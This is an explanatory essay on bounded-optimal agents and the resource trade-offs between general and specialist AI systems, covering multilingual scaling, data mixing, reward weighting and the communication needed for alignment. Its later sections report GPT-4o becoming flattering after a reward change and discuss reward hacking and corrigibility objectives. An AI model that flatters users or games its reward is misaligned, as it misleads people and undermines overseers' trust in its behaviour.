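
Russell and Subramanian proved that they could construct bounded-optimal agents of a simple kind. Each agent has a set of procedures with known running times and average quality. It runs some of them in sequence and, when time runs out, acts on the answer from the best one it has finished.

With a known deadline, the best program is the procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the result's value by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. But if the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in sequence can beat running any one alone. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. One procedure has a quality of 0.5 and takes 1 second, so its expected quality is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Another has a quality of 0.9 and takes 5 seconds, so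 its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An agent that runs the quick one and then the slow one has the quick answer from second 1 and the better answer from second 6, for an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

Russell and Subramanian applied this to a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must reject the current letter if it hasn't finished by then. A real sorter that LeCun and others described in 1992 used one neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian simulated a choice among 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rises from 59% at 1 second to 99% at 5 seconds.

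The simulated sorter worked best with about six letters a minute. At that rate, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The sequence rejected fewer letters because a fast network had often produced an answer before the next letter arrived. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular. The exact gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, but the example shows how a designer can improve an agent without giving it more computing power.

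### Allowing for a faster machine

The strict definition is sensitive to small details, since a tiny change in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l has this property if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every other program l′

Here V* is the lowest value that a program achieves in any environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine with k times the speed or memory of M. In other words, a program has basically the right design if it can match any other program when given a faster machine or more memory.

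With this looser standard, they constructed a single program that works for every deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. For a deadline of 5 seconds, it needs the 8-second program, and running the first four programs takes up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, this takes less than 4 seconds. The same factor of four is enough for any deadline if each program is optimal for its own deadline. If nothing signals that time is up, the combined program needs an aspiration level like Simon's as its stopping rule.

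This generalist can cope with any deadline, but always for the same task. The constant k can also hide the trade-off among different goals. A robot that splits its processor equally between cleaning and guarding may need one twice as fast to match both specialists, but with k = 2 it would count as being as good as they are.

### Finding the best program

If the designer does the search instead of the agent, it still takes time, and the designer's time is limited too. For the mail sorter, the search is manageable. Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal sequence has its networks in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, that still leaves 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion, but their method needs only on the order of 1.3 million steps. The agent can also learn its procedures from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best of its kind, and each estimate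 of quality is within 0.01, the finished program is at most 0.04 below the optimum.

These results depend on the agents' very simple form. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for larger classes of programs. For example, they could not yet identify the best chess program for an 8-megabyte PC. A designer who could simulate the opponents could in principle find it by testing every program, because there are finitely many programs and tournament games end. The problem is therefore computable, but this method is intractable.

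The definition therefore guarantees that a best program exists but gives no practical way to find or recognize it. AIXI has a similar weakness, but a bounded-optimal program could at least run on the given machine. Russell and Subramanian also suspected that starting with a calculatively rational design and adding shortcuts for speed is a poor way to approach bounded optimality. They admitted that they had not proved this.

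### Weights on goals

Bounded optimality requires a probability for each environment and a utility for each outcome. Suppose a robot has to clean and guard, and only three programs fit in its memory. The first scores 0.9 at cleaning and 0.2 at guarding, the second scores 0.2 and 0.9, and the third scores 0.7 at both. The third program is bounded-optimal if cleaning has between 29% and 71% of the weight. Above that range the first program is, and below it the second is. The memory limit creates this trade-off, but it is the same for all three programs, so only the weights determine whether the best one is a generalist.

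Wang's openness requirement challenges this approach, because nobody can assign probabilities to tasks that nobody has thought of. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang argues that minor revisions can't adapt the traditional models to insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), assembles a new process for each problem from small inference steps instead of choosing from a given set of programs. It divides its time among tasks according to priorities based on its experience, and it may handle the same task differently the second time.

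NARS still falls under Russell and Subramanian's definition. It is a program on a finite machine, and what it learns is part of its internal state, so it is one of the candidates for the best program on that machine. Russell and Subramanian expected that an agent whose program is too small for its world might have to rewrite that program as it becomes obsolete. Designers rarely know all the tasks an agent will face, as Wang says, but they need at least rough weights on those tasks to judge whether NARS's way of dividing its time is better than one that neglects different tasks.

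## What breadth costs in real systems

The views differ most on how much performance a system loses, or how much more budget it needs, for each skill its designers add. LeCun's group expects the loss or added budget to be large, while those who think real problems share a common structure expect it to be small. Researchers can measure this, and the measurements are clearest for languages, because researchers can count them and test them all in the same way.

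### Adding languages

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text, and its *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. If developers add languages without enlarging the model, its loss in each language tends to rise. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality*. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it in 774 training runs on web text in more than 400 languages. Their models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, and they tested them in 48 languages. This formula fitted the results well:

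L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

- L is the loss in one language, and L∞ is the part of it that no model could remove.
- K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in that language.
- A, B, α and β are constants that describe how loss falls as models and data grow.
- φ and ψ describe the effect of adding languages. If both were zero, it would cost a language nothing to share a model with others.

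Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so additional languages use up some of the model's capacity. But ψ was −0.04, which means each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from the others.

*ATLAS* (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), a summary of the study on Google's research site, reports that doubling the number of languages without any loss of quality takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.96. Training a second single-language model instead would double it. The table compares the two options relative to one single-language model. Its last row extends the formula to 100 languages.

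| Languages | Parameters, one shared model | Parameters, separate models | Training computation, one shared model | Training computation, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 2 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 100 | about 3 | 100 | about 87 | 100 |

A shared model saves little training computation but a great deal of memory. Unrelated goals would need memory in proportion to their number, so the memory saving implies that languages have a lot in common. But each query takes more computation because it runs through all the shared model's parameters. Compared with a Swahili-only model, a model that also covers one other language uses 18% more computation per Swahili query, and one that covers 99 others uses about three times as much.

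These figures are averages, and some pairs of languages work much better together in training than others. To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts and compared each with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language alone. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens to predict that language equally well, half of them are in that language, so the second language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

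Norwegian benefited most from Swedish and German, Malay from Indonesian, and Arabic from Hebrew. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't, so the languages in a typical pair interfere with each other. This is compatible with a negative ψ, since the score comes from models of a fixed size, in which competition for capacity can outweigh the benefit languages get from each other.

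An earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, assumed that the loss in each language family depends only on that family's share of the training data. Longpre and colleagues tested that study's formula and their own on language mixtures they had not used to fit either one. The earlier formula explained 70% of the variation in loss. Theirs explained 82% when it accounted for particular languages helping or hurting each other, and 66% when it didn't.

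### Specialists and generalists at the same budget

Someone who needs a model for a single language can train one from scratch or start from an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues found that starting from the multilingual model gives better results at first, but training from scratch overtakes it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Broad knowledge therefore helps a single-language model most when the training budget is small.

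A fairer test of LeCun's argument gives the generalist as much training computation as all the specialists together. Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple ran such a test in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026). They sorted web documents into 16 groups by meaning, trained one model on all of them, then trained 16 copies of it further, each on one group. A router sends each question to the copy whose documents it most resembles. On eight question-answering tests, the specialists did 1.5 to 2% better than a single model of the same size trained with as much computation as all of them combined.

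Much of this came from the general training that the specialists shared. In one experiment with a budget of 720 billion tokens, the copies shared the first 340 billion, which left only about 24 billion for each specialist. Their predictions for specialized texts, such as court opinions and scientific papers, were about 9% better than the single model's by a standard measure. But when Seto and colleagues trained 16 models of this size separately from the start, the models did much worse than a single generalist.

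The team of specialists also needs 16 times as much storage as the generalist, although it takes no more computation to run, since only one copy answers each question. In a smaller experiment, all 16 specialists together averaged 61.5% on the tests. Keeping only the two most relevant to each test reduced the average to 61.0%, and keeping the same two for every test reduced it to 59.6%. For a phone with room for only one model, the generalist would be the better choice if the owner asks about all kinds of subjects.

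Seto and colleagues used random phone books to show that overlap between tasks affects whether a network should specialize. They trained a small network for a limited time on two books of 80,000 entries each. When the books had nothing in common, the best plan was to spend 20 to 40% of the training on both and then split the network into two specialists. A network trained on both books throughout got almost no numbers right. When the books were identical, splitting wasted training. Most real tasks overlap partially.

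Specialization can also make a small model as good as a larger one. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the data company DatologyAI mixed a small amount of specialized text into the general training of a 1-billion-parameter model, then trained it further on the specialized text alone. On mathematical proofs, it beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen the specialized text only in the last stage. On music notation it closed 81% of the gap between small and large models, but on chemistry only 23%. The company attributes the weak chemistry result to chemistry texts resembling ordinary web pages, from which a general model already learns a good deal. The small model costs more to train, and the company estimates that it pays for itself only after processing about a trillion tokens.

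*Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports a similar result for vision. A small network trained on images and other sensor data from one space outperformed general networks that take four times as much computation to run. But designers have to train a new network for each space, so this approach would suit a robot vacuum cleaner that stays in one flat better than one that cleans a different office every day.

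Breadth can be a disadvantage even when all the agents use similar models. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), software agents bid against each other for the right to work on parts of a financial question. One agent had access to all four search and reading tools, and its creators expected it might take over the market, but specialists often outbid it. The paper's explanation is that the generalist had to fit instructions for every kind of subproblem into one prompt, while each specialist could use its whole prompt for one kind. Winning an auction is only indirect evidence of better work, but the prompt is a good example of a finite resource that breadth uses up.

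### Storing many skills and running a few

*Mixture-of-experts* models combine specialists inside a single network. Some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The router and the experts learn together, so nobody has to sort the training documents by topic first. Mixtral, which the company Mistral released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and stores about 47 billion parameters. For each token, it uses two experts per layer and only about 13 billion parameters in total.

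This design lets developers add experts, and with them capacity for more languages or facts, without increasing the computation for each token. The system must still keep every expert in memory, because the next token may use any of them. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues found that additional experts improve memorization more than reasoning. This makes sense if memorization depends mainly on storage and reasoning mainly on computation.

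LeCun's group cites such models in favour of specialization, but the experts don't have to correspond to subjects. Mistral's researchers found no obvious difference between the experts Mixtral used for biology abstracts and those it used for philosophy papers. The specialists Seto and colleagues trained are closer to what LeCun's group has in mind, because each has its own subject and a question goes to only one of them.

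### Skills lost through fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. This changes parameters that the model also uses for other things, so it can damage old skills. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*.

Average test scores can hide this damage. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning. If it then gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right, and ten right that it used to get wrong, its score is still 80. To measure forgetting, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers to individual questions and subtracts the changes expected from lucky guesses. With four options per question, guessing accounts for about 1.3 of the ten losses here.

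The method was applied to nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods, using 12 public tests. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and far lower than in much of the earlier research. Larger models forgot less. Training a general model heavily on code or mathematics caused some losses in all subjects, and rarely improved skills outside the new specialty. The losses were larger with mathematics. Training models to follow instructions or reason step by step often produced large gains in mathematics, with some loss of cultural knowledge.

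Some of what looks like forgetting may be a change in how a model writes its answers. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that answer a question about a US president and then continue with lines of code, which makes the answer hard to find. Including a few examples of the right format in the prompt reduced the problem, so the knowledge was still there.

*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a model trained to translate German into English and English into Czech may do worse at translating German into Czech, because it has learned to produce English when given German. In the same experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and fine-tuning on 54 million sentence pairs caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on 100,000.

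Changes in training can prevent much of this forgetting without a larger model. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a method that makes smaller changes to the parameters while the model's predictions for the new material are still poor. It reduced forgetting by an average of 93%, and the models learned the new material about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. DatologyAI also found less forgetting when specialized text made up 1 to 5% of the general training from the start, and this barely affected the model's general predictions. Models therefore seem to lose most of these skills because of how they are fine-tuned, so the losses are weak evidence of how much a finite network can hold.

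### A general factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained this. AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.73, where 1 means complete agreement. For benchmarks from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, it was still 0.68.

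*Principal component analysis* measures how much of this variation a single score can capture. It replaces the benchmark results with weighted sums called components. The first component accounts for as much of the difference between models as any single weighted sum can. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for about half the variance. Its large weights are all positive, so it works like an overall grade.

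The second component is barely distinguishable from chance. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The remaining components look like noise.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component accounts for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. An earlier study of 591 models found 66%, and the usual figure for people is 40 to 60%. These figures can't be ranked directly because the share depends on the number and variety of tests. Even with four completely unrelated tests, the first component would account for at least 25%. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, studies also disagree on the number of factors, and one found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

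The general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. The later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

A strong general factor can also exist alongside a severe trade-off among skills. Suppose three developers have 10, 20 and 40 units of computation, and each unit adds one point to either coding or mathematics. The first developer's model gets 6 in coding and 4 in mathematics, the second gets 9 and 11, and the third gets 22 and 18. The correlation between the two skills is 0.94, even though each developer could have improved one only by giving up the same amount of the other. Real models differ enormously in their computation budgets, and Epoch AI notes that models released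 years apart differ on almost any task. To measure how much skill a model gives up for breadth, one would have to compare models with equal budgets.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. A better test would use a task unlike anything the models had trained on.

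### Language models in a robot's body

Controlling a humanoid robot seems a good candidate for such a task. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

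OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, had 41. Results varied widely between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and Astra also played every melody on a toy piano, did every sum on an abacus and fitted every part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. Together, the models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

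Developers may have trained the newest models to control robots, which would make this transfer from text to physical movement less impressive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, compares the coding and robot-control ratings of 21 language models. The two ratings are closely correlated (rank correlation 0.81), as one would expect if models control robots by writing programs. But Astra's robot-control rating is 382 points higher than its coding skill predicts, and a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of beating a rival by ten. Fable 5.2 is 190 points above its predicted rating, while other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, are close to their predicted ratings. Playground suspects that some developers have fine-tuned their models for robots, but can't confirm this from public results.

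If so, the test supports both of Epoch AI's explanations. The older models' robot skills came from their coding skills, as in a deep world, while the leading models' additional gains came from work specifically on robots, as in a contingent world.

How a model is connected to a robot also affects what it can do. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. A general system may therefore need a specialized one for some of the work.

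Playground ranks Astra and Fable 5.2, both generalists, above every system designed specifically for robots, but the systems did not have equal budgets. On one set of tests with real robots, the best language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of computation.

### Floridi's conjecture about scope and certainty

A robot that can attempt ten different jobs but fails at four attempts in ten is broad without being reliable. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that no AI can fully be both. The philosopher's formula is:

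C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

- C(M) is the certainty of system M, which is 1 minus its probability of error on the input where it is most likely to fail.
- S(M) is its scope, the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs.
- k is a constant that is the same for all systems.

Large language models have much wider scope than pocket calculators but much less certainty. Floridi recommends combining the two kinds of system, for example by giving a self-driving car a formally verified braking system and a neural network that interprets the camera images.

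The formula doesn't express this plausible intuition well. Floridi states in a footnote that k is less than 1. Kolmogorov complexity is a whole number of bits, so any system whose inputs take even one bit to describe has a scope of at least 1. Such a system would break the rule if it never erred. Floridi exempts trivial devices, but software that engineers have proved correct is not trivial, and Floridi uses it as an example of high certainty. A larger k would avoid this problem.

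A more serious difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure breadth. A short program can list all possible texts, so the set of all texts has very low complexity, even though it is the widest possible range of inputs. A single text recording a million coin tosses is far more complex.

The paper reports no test of the conjecture. It relies on related results, such as the halting problem and the no-free-lunch theorems, and describes the question as open. Floridi suspects the trade-off will turn out to be an empirical regularity, not a theorem. Nobody could test the formula as it stands, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and certainty depends on the worst of all possible inputs. One could test a weaker version by checking whether a model's error rates on familiar tasks rise when developers extend it to new kinds of input but keep its budget fixed.

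### Results that would favour each view

The language experiments would be more informative if researchers repeated them with skills that have little in common, such as folding proteins, playing chess, doing accounts and sorting laundry. If doubling the number of such skills nearly doubled the parameters a model needs, LeCun's group would be right about how much capacity breadth requires. If the increase stayed near the 18% that languages require, the skills would have to share much of their structure, as Goldblum and colleagues expect.

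Hutter's view that only efficiency separates real machines from full generality implies that the gap between a generalist and the best specialists should close as budgets grow. The evidence is mixed. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages harms larger models less, and Seto and colleagues found that larger models benefit from shared training for longer. But Seto and colleagues also found that, for a model of any given size, specialists overtake the generalist once the training budget is large enough.

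People who think computers can't reach human-level intelligence need examples of skills at which computers' performance stays near zero however much developers spend. Laundry is a candidate for now, but relying on it would be risky because robot control is improving quickly. Playground has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025, counting a task as reliably done if a system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. The best system's share of tasks done reliably rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% by November.

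Wang argues that the best design depends on the resources available, as do Russell and Subramanian. A design that performed best at every resource level would be evidence against this view, but so far the best design has varied with resources. Starting from a multilingual model works better for short training runs, while training from scratch works better for long ones. A set of specialist models outperforms a single model only if there is enough memory to store them all.

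## How designers divide finite resources among goals

Suppose a designer has 100 units of computation to divide between two goals, A and B. Using c units on A gives a performance of 1 − e^(−c/20), and using c units on B gives 1 − e^(−c/40). Performance on each goal starts at 0 and approaches 1, and each additional unit adds less than the one before. Reaching the same performance takes twice as many units on B as on A.

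| Division | Units for A | Units for B | Performance on A | Performance on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 100 | 0 | 0.993 | 0 | 0.993 |
| Specialist in B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Equal performance | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.622 |
| Highest total | 42.6 | 57.4 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 1.643 |

The total is highest when the last unit of resources given to goal A adds as much as the last unit given to goal B. Otherwise, moving a unit from one goal to the other would raise the total.

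A division is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other division does better at one goal without doing worse at the other. Here, every division that uses all 100 units is on the frontier. Spending 30 units on A and 50 on B is not on the frontier, because it gives 0.777 for A and 0.713 for B, and the division with the highest total does better at both goals.

The limited budget forces the designer to choose a point on the frontier, but it doesn't determine which one. A common method is to give each goal a weight and maximize the weighted sum of performance. Equal weights give the highest total performance, while giving A one third of the weight makes performance on A and B equal. Spending the whole budget on A maximizes the weighted sum only if A has more than about 98.7% of the weight, and spending it all on B does so only if A has less than about 3.9%.

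The best division also depends on how many units are available. With equal weights and only 13 units, the designer should give them all to A, because the first units add twice as much there as on the other goal. With 400 units, a generalist can reach 0.999 on both goals, so the choice hardly matters.

Maximizing a weighted sum can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose one robot program scores 0.9 at cleaning and 0.2 at guarding, another scores 0.2 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.5 at both. The third is on the Pareto frontier, but no weights select it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted score is always 0.5, while at least one of the other two always scores 0.55 or more. An owner who needs at least 0.4 at both jobs has to set minimum levels instead. This problem doesn't arise in the table's example, where returns diminish smoothly.

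In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel objects to measuring intelligence as a whole in this way. He treats it as open-ended, so no single number or list of numbers captures it, although one can measure aspects such as skill at achieving goals. A designer still has to divide resources among goals, and the division favours some goals over others even if nobody writes down the weights.

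### Mixing the training data

Developers of general-purpose models make much of this choice when they decide how much training text to take from each domain, such as code, medicine or law. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, describe the task as finding the mix h that minimizes a weighted sum:

h* = argmin Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(h, N, D)

- wᵢ is the importance of domain i to the developers.
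- h lists the share of the training data that comes from each domain.
- Lᵢ is the model's loss in domain i, for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

The developers set the weights w, and the best data mix h follows from them. The two can differ because a domain that is hard to learn may need a larger share of the data than its importance alone would justify.

In Dai and Zheng's theory, each domain consists of a few common skills and many rare ones. Domains share the common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, while the rare skills compete for the model's limited capacity. Suppose a model can learn 1,000 skills, and code and law have 200 in common. With equal amounts of data, it learns those 200 and another 400 from each domain, so it has 600 skills in each. Without any overlap, it would have 500 in each.

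Now suppose the developers increase the share of code to 80%, and the loss in each domain falls with the square root of the number of skills learned. The model will then learn about 859 skills in code and 341 in law. The additional code has pushed out legal skills, even though the model is the same size.

This theory predicted losses more accurately than earlier formulas and needed fewer constants. Mixes that Dai and Zheng chose using small models also worked well for larger ones. Their assumption that domains share no rare skills is unrealistic, but in artificial tests the predictions stayed accurate when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped.

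Testing a single data mix at full scale takes a complete training run, as *LinMix* (2026) points out, so researchers train small models on many mixes and use the results to predict the best mix for a large one. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used this method to choose mixes for two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. The first mix was chosen to minimize average loss across seven training domains, and the second to minimize loss on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers outside those domains. The second model did best on OpenHermes. Both models had the same size and number of training tokens, so the difference came from the goal the researchers chose.

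A better data mix can also improve results without a larger budget. *Olmix* (2026) reports that adjusting the mix improved results on a range of tasks by 11.6% over the data's original proportions, which were probably well inside the Pareto frontier. Developers often add or revise data sets during a project. Over five such changes, recalculating only the affected shares worked as well as recalculating the whole mix and took 74% less computation.

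Poolside trained its two Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens of web, code and synthetic text. For the second model, it added a tool, AutoMixer, that predicts how a given mix of training data will trade one capability against another. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both as coding models, but the company believes that mastering coding will lead to general problem solving in all knowledge work. If so, concentrating on code sacrifices less breadth than it seems to. The report's main results are for programming and command-line tasks, so they can't show whether coding skill carries over to other knowledge work.

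### Weighting the training objectives

Developers later train a model with rewards for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness. They must weight these rewards against one another, and changing the weights can change the model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

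OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose frank answers score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while flattering answers score 0.6 and 0.9. Frank answers earn the higher reward when approval has less than about 43% of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even if accuracy still has more than half the weight.

In 2025, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a language model to reason for a requested length, and they published the weight they gave to length relative to correctness. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the model lost 0.0003 points for every token by which it missed the target. A correct answer that was 1,000 tokens too long therefore earned 0.7 points, and one that missed by more than 3,333 tokens earned less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

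### Reasoning time and routing

Designers also have to divide computation among the requests a finished model receives. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, released as a preview in April 2025, let developers set a limit of 0 to 24,576 tokens on its reasoning for each request. More reasoning often helps with hard questions. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%.

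Extra tokens do little to improve answers to easy questions, so a system with a fixed token budget should use them where they improve answers most. To do this, it first has to estimate how hard each question is. Some systems have a router that makes this estimate and then picks a model for each request. Suppose half of all requests are easy. A quick model uses 1 unit of compute per request and correctly answers 80% of easy requests and 30% of hard ones. A slow model uses 10 units and correctly answers 85% of easy requests and 80% of hard ones. A router that sends only the hard requests to the slow model gets 80% of all requests right and uses an average of 5.5 units. Sending a random half of the requests to the slow model uses the same amount of compute but gets only 69% right.

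OpenAI introduced a router of this kind in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The router broke down for part of the launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In December OpenAI stopped routing free users' requests automatically and gave them the fast model by default. Accuracy was only one of the goals, because slower answers also took more of users' time and more of the company's computation.

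Goertzel favours having a system's parts cooperate instead of only dividing resources among them. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* calls this "cognitive synergy". Learning processes share their intermediate results and help each other when one gets stuck. For example, a robot's logical reasoning might rule out most of the routes that its trial-and-error learning would otherwise have to test. Goertzel considers this cooperation essential for general intelligence with limited resources. However, sharing results requires a common format, and converting them into that format also takes computation.

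### The cost of agreeing on goals

Even a specialized agent may have several goals to balance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the complexity of an agent's goals and the generality of its abilities as separate properties. A self-driving car, for example, does only one job but has to balance speed and comfort against safety, so designers need to find out how much people care about each.

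*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on such goals. The model has N agents, including at least one human, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different prior beliefs. They tell each other what score they expect, and each message lets the others rule out some states. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

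Suppose two residents and a robot vacuum cleaner have to agree about clean floors, quiet and the cat's safety, so N and M are both 3. With ε = 0.1, they haven't reached agreement if the robot expects a safety score of 0.9 and one resident expects 0.6, even if they agree about the floors.

Nayebi proved that, in the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to:

M · N² · log(1/ε)

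Stating a score to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and in the worst case every pair of agents must do this for every objective. Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles the number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Communication is a finite resource separate from computation, and this limit applies even to perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power.

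Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the formula supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For a million objectives, two agents and ε = 1/1,024, it gives 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes, ignoring the constant factor. That is tiny compared with the 30 trillion tokens Poolside used, but people have to supply much of this information. Someone who answered one yes-or-no question per second, eight hours a day, would need almost four years to give 40 million answers.

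In Nayebi's extreme case, every state of the world needs its own objective. Just 50 yes-or-no features allow about 10^15 states, so reaching agreement would be hopeless. Human values are probably less fragmented, since people who object to cruelty to cats usually object to cruelty to dogs. Unrelated objectives require more communication for much the same reason that unrelated goals use up memory.

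Nayebi also proved that agents with unlimited computation can always reach agreement. The number of messages is at most proportional to:

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

Here D is the number of possible states. The first term covers the messages needed to reach common prior beliefs, and the second covers those needed to reach agreement from there. The messages can be as simple as "high", "medium" or "low". For the robot and the two residents, with 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 590 million messages, whereas the lower limit is about 90 bits. The amount of communication actually needed could lie anywhere between them. For one common type of exchange, in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs much, Nayebi raised the lower limit so that it also grows with the number of states.

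Agents with limited computation have to estimate each other's beliefs from samples, which can take far longer. Even for two agents with one objective, common prior beliefs and very loose standards, Nayebi calculates that the number of steps could have about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long.

The lower limit for rare events is more informative. If two agents disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may need about a million samples to discover the disagreement. In the worst case, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended, is inevitable somewhere in any large environment. The theorem implies that random testing will miss some rare situations,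 but it doesn't show that a system will behave badly in any of them, which reward hacking requires.

Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations, rather than trying to cover everything equally. Concentrating tests this way is sound even if real values are simpler than the worst case. Suppose the robot finds the balcony door open once in a million runs. Then 100,000 random test runs have about a 90% chance of never including an open door. A tester can instead open the door and see what the robot does.

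### Ranking goals in order

In a companion paper, Nayebi proposes five objectives for *corrigibility*, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it and shut it down. In order of priority, the objectives are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the off-switch. A weighted sum of the objectives guarantees this only if the weights are far enough apart. Otherwise, a large enough reward for the task could outweigh the loss of the off-switch.

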